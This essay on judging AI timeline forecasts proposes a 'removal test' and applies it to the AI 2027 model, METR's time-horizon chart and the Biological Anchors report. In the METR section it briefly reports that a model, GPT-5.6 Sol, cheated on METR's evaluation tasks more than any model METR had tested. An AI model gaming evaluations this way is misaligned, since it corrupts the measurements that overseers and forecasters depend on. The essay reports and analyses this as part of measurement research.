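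Holden Karnofsky made a related distinction while he was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes two ways to make a decision. In sequence thinking, someone breaks the question into steps, makes a best guess about each and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, someone looks at the question from several perspectives, sees what decision each supports, and limits the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain.

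Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonize space. A sequence thinker multiplies the value of colonizing space by the small chance that the research makes a difference. The value is so large that the space charity can win even after heavy discounts for uncertainty. A cluster thinker treats that calculation as one unreliable argument for the space charity, and favors the vaccination charity because it has a more reliable estimate of lives saved, a better organization and more support from experts.

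Karnofsky's main complaint about sequence thinking is that one bad step can ruin the result. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Hanson listed ten conditions and gave each a 50 to 80 percent chance. The chance that all ten hold is about 11 percent at 80 percent each, and about 0.1 percent at 50 percent each. If the right figure for one of them is 1 in 100,000, the combined chance is practically zero.

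Another reason strengthens the case for a forecast if it supports the conclusion separately, but makes the conclusion less likely if it is an extra step that the conclusion requires. Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk is a sequence of required steps, so a critic can undermine it by showing that just one of them is very unlikely.

Karnofsky's argument applies only partly to AI timelines. He claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not more accurate beliefs. Someone can choose the vaccination charity without deciding how likely people are to colonize space, but a forecaster has to give a date or a probability. His more relevant point is that successful prediction systems, such as those in politics and finance, usually combine several models and don't let any one dominate.

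Karnofsky also associates cluster thinking with demanding stronger support for stranger conclusions. He expects forgotten steps and inflated probabilities to make unusual plans look better than they are, so correcting these mistakes should usually move people back toward the normal view. In AI, the normal view has recently been a poor guide. In the summer of 2026, for example, it suggested that AI would not solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Karnofsky uses both cluster thinking and sequence thinking, and he considers sequence thinking better for exposing assumptions and reaching new insights.

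### Foxes, hedgehogs and futurists

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known test of whether people who look at a question from many sides forecast better. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. Tetlock also used a questionnaire about how the experts think to place them on a scale from hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, to foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and are more comfortable with contradictions. He took both terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

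The foxes were better calibrated than the hedgehogs and better at telling apart events that would and wouldn't happen. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialties. An expert's style of thinking mattered more than whether they were on the political left or right.

But even the foxes did worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock also couldn't assign people a way of thinking at random, so foxes may have been more accurate for some other reason, such as being more cautious. Hedgehogs sometimes predicted dramatic changes that others missed, though they also raised many false alarms. Averaging scores over hundreds of ordinary questions gives little credit for those correct predictions, but they might matter a great deal to a government preparing for a rare upheaval.

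Later evidence is less clear. In the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, weighing conflicting considerations did not raise the rationale score. One forecaster who considers several perspectives is also no substitute for several forecasters. GiveWell quotes Tetlock's remark that foxes can do in their heads roughly what a group of hedgehogs would do together. But Winkler and Clemen's *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (2004) found that averaging the judgments of more experts generally improved accuracy much more than having one expert use more methods. The participants were estimating correlations rather than AI progress, but the result makes sense because one person's methods all rely on the same person's judgment.

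A hedgehog's big idea may also have happened to be right about AI. Sarma and colleagues call people "scaling maximalists" if they expect AGI to come mainly from giving current kinds of AI more computing power, with AI helping with the research. They name *AI 2027* as the most detailed statement of this view, and its predictions have held up better than most. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters, who are often described as foxes, underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did. These results cover a few closely related questions over a few years, so they don't overturn Tetlock's finding, but they show that a reader can't pick the better AI forecaster by thinking style alone.

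In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the programmer and blogger Dan Luu checked well-known futurists' old predictions about technology where they were specific enough to judge. He also compared the futurists' methods with those of several people who weren't professional futurists.

| Predictor | Share correct, by Luu's count | Method, according to Luu |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | 3% | Assuming that technology will solve most problems |
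| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Assuming that exponential progress will continue |
| Patrick Dixon | 10% | Extending current trends, with less optimism |
| Steve Yegge | 50% | Deep knowledge of the software industry |
| Bryan Caplan | 100% | Betting against other people's extreme claims |

Luu couldn't score several others, including Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, because their predictions were mostly too vague. The least accurate futurists tended to apply one favorite idea to everything, which fits Tetlock's description of hedgehogs. Those who did better usually knew a field in detail or made cautious claims.

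The percentages don't measure skill on a common scale. Luu graded the predictions alone, and each person had chosen different things to predict. Caplan, an economist, mostly bet that something surprising would not happen, and anyone can win many bets that way. Kurzweil made detailed predictions about technology decades ahead, which even a good forecaster would often get wrong. Someone with a low score can also have made a good forecast. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level in 2029. This once seemed far too early, but it is now later than the date the AI Futures Project considers most likely for AI that can replace the best human researchers. If Kurzweil is right, that will partly vindicate the idea that Luu blamed for many of his misses.

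### How listeners combine arguments

When two arguments are independent, adding a weak one to a strong one should make a conclusion slightly more likely. Suppose the strong argument multiplies the odds by 8 and the weak one by 1.2. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the strong argument alone raises the probability to 47 percent, and both together raise it to 52 percent. A listener who averaged the two arguments would multiply the odds by only about 3.1 (the geometric mean) and end up at 26 percent, so hearing the weak argument as well would leave them much less convinced.

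In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to make predictions about individuals from short descriptions. For example, social work students judged how likely a client was to be a child abuser. They gave less weight to real warning signs when the description also included irrelevant details.

Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz found a similar effect with information that was slightly favorable instead of irrelevant. In *The Presenter's Paradox* (2012), people offered to pay an average of $242 for an iPod Touch with a case, but only $177 when the package also included a free song download. Yet 92 percent of those choosing which package to offer buyers picked the one with the download. People also thought a $750 fine for littering was harsher than the same fine plus two hours of community service. The researchers concluded that presenters add up the parts of a package,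 while the people judging it average them.

Simple averaging can't be the whole explanation, because more arguments are sometimes more persuasive. Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students three or nine arguments for requiring a new exam before graduation. When the exam wouldn't affect them, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, even if the arguments were poor. When it might affect them, nine good arguments were more persuasive than three, but nine poor ones were less persuasive than three. Readers with little at stake in an AI forecast may therefore be impressed by a long list of reasons without noticing that they are poor.

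*Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* (2023), a forum post written with AI risk in mind, claims that people judge a conclusion by the average quality of the arguments for it. The evidence is mostly personal experience. One commenter, who often had to explain why they expected advanced AI soon, would list their reasons from most to least important. Listeners challenged the first reason they doubted and rejected the whole list if the commenter couldn't defend it. The commenter suspected that giving only the best two reasons would have worked better.

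This fits the experiments on dilution and packages, but it has other explanations. Another commenter pointed out that a doubtful claim is the easiest thing to respond to, so listeners may talk about it even if the stronger reasons have changed their minds. Someone else suggested that people add arguments up but stop listening once the case starts to sound implausible. None of the experiments tested a conversation about AI, so they don't settle which of these happens in one.

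Penalizing a weak argument can be sensible, as the post acknowledges. Someone who offers an obviously bad reason may have poor judgment, so their better-sounding reasons may have flaws that the listener can't see. This matters much less when the listener can check the other reasons than when they have to take them on trust. If someone expects AI to automate most programming soon because of METR's measurements and because a chatbot fixed their website, the website story adds almost nothing, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from METR's measurements.

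## How to find a forecast that rests on one argument

A single-argument forecast is one whose conclusion would fail or change greatly without one particular argument or assumption, even if the forecaster offers several models, a dozen charts and a long list of reasons. A reader can check for this with a removal test, which involves removing or changing one argument or assumption at a time and seeing how far the forecast's date or probability moves. Anyone can do a rough version, and critics have done more exact ones for some of the best-known AI forecasts.

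### The procedure

1. List the arguments, each as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "AI is improving fast" is too vague to remove, but "the length of coding task AI can complete doubles every four months" is specific enough. Include anything the forecaster assumes without arguing for it, such as a steady supply of chips.
2. Trace each argument to its original data. A news story may cite a blog post that cites a chart, so keep going until the references lead to whoever took the measurement. That is how Grace found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's study.
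3. Merge arguments that share a source. Three forecasts built on one set of test results count for little more than one.
4. Remove each remaining argument in turn and estimate what would be left. If the forecaster published a model, change the input and run it again. Otherwise, look for a date the forecaster gave before the argument existed, or ask what date they would give without it.
5. Look for a critic who has done this with the model's code. Most readers can't check a program, but they can read a critic's results and see whether the forecasters accepted them.

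Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2031 and cites a trend in test scores, a survey of researchers and record investment. The forecast rests on the trend if the forecaster would say 2045 without it, but 2032 without the survey or the investment.

Before removing reasons one at a time to see whether the forecast changes, readers should combine any that are the same measurement under different names. Otherwise, removing one of them would leave the forecast unchanged because the other would still support it, and both would look unimportant even when the whole forecast depends on them.

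### The model behind *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a model to forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal went through the model's roughly 300 lines of code for *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The forecasters put it at 15 minutes for 80 percent success in early 2025, and projected it forward until it reached a target they took to indicate a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland set the target at ten years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. They added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortened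 the total because they expected AI to help with AI research.

Everything then depends on how quickly the horizon grows. The forecasters gave a bit over 40 percent of the probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. They gave about as much to steady doubling, and the rest to slowing growth. On the accelerating curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Adding up the first n doublings gives:

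Months needed = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. After that point the formula gives meaningless answers, such as the negative number of hours with an imaginary part that titotal got for 2030. The code avoids this by stopping at the target, so the infinity alone doesn't make the curve wrong, but it does affect which inputs matter.

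At 2,000 working hours a year, getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16.3 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings take on the accelerating curve when one input changes at a time, without allowing for AI speeding up research.

| Change to the curve | Months to reach the target |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| Target of 1.5 months instead of ten years | 29 |
| Starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes | 45 |
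| First doubling takes 7 months instead of 4.5 | 57 |
| Each doubling takes 5 percent less time instead of 10 | 51 |
| Each doubling takes the same time | 73 |

On the accelerating curve, Lifland's target takes only eight months longer to reach than Jurkovic's, though it is 80 times as long. Dividing the starting horizon by 60 billion also adds only eight months, whereas it would add more than 13 years if the doubling time were constant. The forecast date therefore depends almost entirely on the assumptions that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

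A Reddit user ran the whole model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is too short for an AI to do anything useful. The model still gave an even chance of a superhuman coder by 2035, and its most likely date was mid-2026. The median was later than the original one, which was August 2027 with Lifland's settings, because more than half of the runs used the other curves. In the runs on the accelerating curve, the present ability of AI had little influence on the forecast.

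### Where the 10 percent came from

The forecasters gave the 4.5 months a wide range, from 2.5 to 9, but they fixed the 10 percent and barely explained it. According to titotal, they offered four reasons for expecting acceleration.

The first reason was that companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them. But if companies had held earlier models longer before release, the models were finished further apart than their release dates suggest, so recent progress was slower than it looked. Lifland agreed to drop this reason. The second reason was the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, when the horizon doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven. That period contained few models, and METR had warned that the faster growth might reflect a one-time gain from training AI to act as an agent.

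The third was that moving from week-long to year-long tasks may require fewer new skills than moving from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can do many week-long jobs by following tutorials, but a year-long project usually requires experience. The last was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the horizon's growth must eventually exceed any steady doubling. At the time, the forecasters weren't sure that the horizon would ever become infinite, or that this was much evidence about the next few years.

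By the standards of the removal test, a large part of the forecast rested on an intuition about long tasks. The data couldn't settle the matter, because METR had measured only 11 leading models. titotal drew six curves that someone could defend as consistent with those measurements, without endorsing any of them:

| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
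| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Some of these curves ignore early data points, for reasons that sound plausible but are hard to test. The two most aggressive curves have now failed. In November 2026, Naam reported Todd's estimate that the best available models can do tasks that take 30 to 40 hours, compared with about 250 hours in a month and a half of work.

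titotal also tested the model by running it backward. The code assumed that AI was already making research on algorithms 1.1 times as fast, and that the speed-up would grow to several times that by the arrival of a superhuman coder. Run back to 2022, it implied a speed-up of about 0.6, as though AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The cause turned out to be a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and Lifland's final value of 8.5, which is 3.1. Lifland had meant to average only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a speed-up of 1.9. Fixing this moved his median nine months later.

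### The other method

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps", and argued that it depended less on the shape of the curve. It first estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. It then extends the time horizon to a lower target than the first method used, and adds time for several remaining gaps, such as working on much larger codebases.

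The write-up included a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores. The curve levels off at a maximum score, which the forecasters had to guess because you can't tell from the early part of such a curve where it will flatten. When titotal used a program to fit the maximum too, the result was a limit that AI had nearly reached already. The code never used the fitted curve. Each forecaster entered a range of dates instead, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the 80 percent interval from the fit. The forecasters said the fit had informed their judgment, and they later made the distinction between the two clearer.

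The second method partly passes the removal test. With the forecasters' central estimates, the time-horizon step takes about 18 months and the gaps take about 24, so replacing the accelerating curve with a steady one changes the result much less. But the estimates for the gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The two methods also aren't independent arguments, because both include a time-horizon step and an allowance for AI speeding up research. When titotal removed that allowance from the second method, Lifland's median moved four years later.

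### What the authors replied

The *AI 2027* team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, disagreed with most of the criticisms and published a long response at the end of 2025. They said anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In their view, the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be much earlier on the same curve.

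This is a good answer to the nanosecond test. Moving 36 doublings back along the curve makes the first doubling take about 16 years, and the horizon wouldn't become infinite for more than 160 years. The answer also confirms that if forecasters use the current doubling time to work out where they are on the curve, the forecast depends on their knowing that time accurately and having good reason to believe in the curve.

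They now took a stronger position on that point, arguing that the horizon will probably become infinite. METR defines the horizon relative to people, so an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite one. They also argued that long tasks depend most on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another better than specialized knowledge does. They concluded that they should have given acceleration more than 45 percent. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither implies 10 percent, and Lifland admitted to being highly uncertain about the exact shape.

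In an earlier reply, Lifland had given something close to a removal test. An updated version of the model gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He wrote that the chance would be much lower, but still above 10 percent, for someone very confident that growth had no built-in acceleration. The early date therefore rested mainly, but not entirely, on acceleration.

Kokotajlo offered a different defense, saying that the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing *AI 2027* before METR published its chart, so the chart had not caused their forecast. He later said they had chosen 2027 because it was his median at the time, which he based on expected gains from training AI agents and a crude early version of the second method. The later modeling helped move his median to 2028. The team estimated that the timelines model took about 5 percent as much effort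 as the scenario.

This helps the forecasters in one way, because their belief did not depend entirely on METR's data. But it also means that the model many readers took for the basis of the forecast was mostly a check on it. To run the removal test on the belief itself, readers would have to examine the earlier reasons, which the team published in much less detail.

Later corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved the first method's median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. The updated version also gave the 10 percent a range. The new model at the end of 2025 dropped RE-Bench but kept the same kind of accelerating curve, with a central value of 8 percent. The productivity and revenue methods that the group added in August 2026 don't use the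 time horizon.

### One chart under many forecasts

Many forecasts that look separate rely on METR's time-horizon chart. The AI Futures Project has called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), METR has about 30 employees, and AI researchers and Wall Street investors have become obsessed with its chart.

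Forecasts from different people can rely on the same METR measurements. In early 2026 a METR researcher published a model of when AI would automate nearly all AI research. A progress report by METR (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, which itself used METR's time horizons, so it is not an independent second opinion on that group's forecast. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* took METR's 2026 figures as a sign that AGI might be only about three years away. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours comes from Anthropic's index of test scores, but he used past METR results to convert the scores into task lengths. The groups also share people, such as Jurkovic, who now contributes to METR's measurements.

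METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50 percent chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since an AI usually finishes much faster than a person.

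A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do half of all two-hour jobs. The people METR hires don't know the project, so they take about as long as a new employee would. METR has found horizons growing at similar rates in other fields, but expects the horizons themselves to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands across all economically valuable work.

The trend depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The new collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people completing only five of them, and the lengths of the rest were estimates.

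### What the critics of the chart found

Some criticisms affect the level of the curve and others affect its slope, but the slope matters more for forecasts. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that 50 percent success is a low bar and that software is only one kind of work. Raising the bar lowers the level of the curve. In May 2026 the leading model's horizon was at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and about three hours at 80 percent. If horizons double every four months, the 80 percent horizon would reach 16 hours in nine or ten months. METR says the trends at the two success rates are very similar, though it has too few tasks to measure horizons at 99 percent.

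Witkin went further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people and rarely have a penalty for mistakes, and the human times come from a small sample drawn largely from METR's own circles. METR had acknowledged the problems with the tasks, which are serious for anyone using a time horizon to predict when jobs will be lost. But Witkin's conclusion seems too strong, because the chart did capture a large, real improvement in AI's ability to write software.

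Statistics can also expose problems that aren't visible on the chart. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. According to figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the horizon rose from four minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, so part of that growth was over the easier range. This doesn't favor the sceptics, however, because the horizon then grew 18-fold in 14 months over the harder range, reaching about 12 hours by February 2026.

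The biggest challenge to the slope comes from work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on test scores are 33 and 41 times as long. That gap is about five doublings, so results at work would trail test scores by less than two years at the recent pace if both grew equally fast. But Naam reports slow growth at OpenAI, which suggests that the two are not growing at the same rate.

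The same company's data look better if a lower success rate is acceptable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. So AI did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. Success also varied widely by kind of task, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. A forecaster who thinks AI must be reliable on all these tasks has good reason to expect a later date than one who thinks it must be useful on most of them.

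METR warns that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, because AI now solves too many of its hardest tasks for METR to find the limits of what AI can do. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. R&D World reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The difference is about four and a half doublings, or 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

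METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20, 2026, and adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI is still improving exponentially on some of them but remains weaker where the work requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. If AI research depends heavily on that kind of judgment, a forecast that extends the trend in coding will be too early.

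### Running the test on the November forecast

The AI Futures Project's newest forecast depends less on the time horizon than its earlier ones, but a reader can still apply the removal test to it without using any code. METR's study of Anthropic was enough to move Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher about three years earlier. According to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

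METR's study can count for less in another person's forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi describes making only minor changes, having already taken the AI companies' own reports into account. Without the study, Zvi's expectations would be nearly the same. But they rely more on the word of companies that gain from being believed, so depending less on the study doesn't make them better founded.

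### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report seems to rest on several arguments rather than one. Cotra used six methods, which the report called anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another was all the computation that evolution needed to produce brains, which is about 10^17 times as much. A third started from the amount of information in the human genome. The other three were based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, on tasks with short, medium or long waits for feedback. Cotra gave no anchor more than about 30 percent of the weight, and the forecast's central date was around 2050.

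All six of Cotra's anchors relied on the same estimates of how quickly computing would get cheaper, how quickly developers would increase their spending on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount required. Cotra needed these estimates because an anchor gives only an amount of computation, not a date. A reader who removed the anchors one at a time would have found the forecast fairly robust, but would not have tested the estimates they shared.

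In the report's long-run assumptions, the price of computing halved about every 2.5 years, spending doubled every two years, and the computation needed for a given result halved every two to three years. Together these amount to about 1.3 doublings a year in what developers can achieve. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms for language models had been halving the required computation about every eight months. Changing only that input gives 2.4 doublings a year. Ignoring the report's limit on spending, the wait changes like this:

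| Increase an anchor requires | With the 2020 assumptions | With faster algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| A million times | 15 years | 8 years |
| A billion times | 23 years | 12 years |
| A trillion times | 31 years | 17 years |

The wait becomes 46 percent shorter whichever anchor is right. The report's date now looks roughly two decades too late, mainly because of algorithmic progress but also because of the growth of computing power. Epoch AI has found that the computation used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, while Cotra's long-run assumptions about prices and spending imply less than twofold growth. Updating these inputs was enough to produce the later analyses' dates of around 2030.

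Nobody can call the 2050 date wrong yet, because the AI it describes hasn't arrived. In 2022, Cotra moved the date to about 2040. Because the report stated its assumptions as numbers, others could see which had become outdated and replace them.

In step 4 of the procedure, a reader should remove shared inputs as well as whole arguments. The important input was easy to miss in *AI 2027* because it was a single number in the code, and in *Biological Anchors* because the anchors were more interesting and attracted most of the debate.

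### Where the test misleads

A forecast can rest on one argument and still deserve trust. The astronomers in Goldman's eclipse example rely on a single theory of how the Earth and Moon move, but that theory has correctly predicted many eclipses. When a forecast fails the removal test, a reader can check how well its one argument has worked before. METR's trend has a few years of results behind it, which is enough to support a forecast for next year but provides little evidence about tasks that take a decade.

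A fragile model can also make a fairly accurate prediction. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, the accelerating curve alone predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 2.4 hours for May 2026, and METR measured about three. But steady doubling every 4.5 months predicts 1.9 hours, so the first year of data barely distinguishes the two curves, although they reach the ten-year target three years apart. The early results were evidence for a fast current pace, which both curves share, and much weaker evidence for the acceleration that titotal criticized.

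Correcting a model's mistakes doesn't always bring its forecast closer to the outcome. The faulty version of *AI 2027*'s first method gave August 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the corrected one gave November 2029. Lifland now expects a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. If he is right, the faulty version will have been more accurate. The bugs would still be worth fixing, because that accuracy would have come from luck or from an omission in the model that offset them.

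For the same reason, a successful critique of a model isn't evidence that its conclusion is false. Someone who gave a superhuman coder a 15 percent chance by the end of 2027, then raised that to 40 percent after seeing the model, should return to about 15 percent after learning that the model was unsound. Dropping to 2 percent would require a separate argument for a later date. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast because it would probably be very shaky too, and recommended plans that work under very different timelines. The *AI 2027* team agreed but added that such plans have to cover early dates.

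The opposite mistake is to be reassured by a long list of forecasts that share assumptions. titotal's six curves disagree by many years, but most of them rest on the assumptions that current trends will continue, that a superhuman coder is possible in the near future, and that METR's horizon is a reasonable measure of progress. Removing any one curve leaves all three assumptions in place. A reader can test the third by supposing that success on tidy, automatically scored tasks is a poor guide to performance on messy work, then checking which forecasts would change. Every forecast traced above to METR's chart would. The AI Futures Project's calculation from company revenue might not, because customers pay for AI that helps with their actual work.
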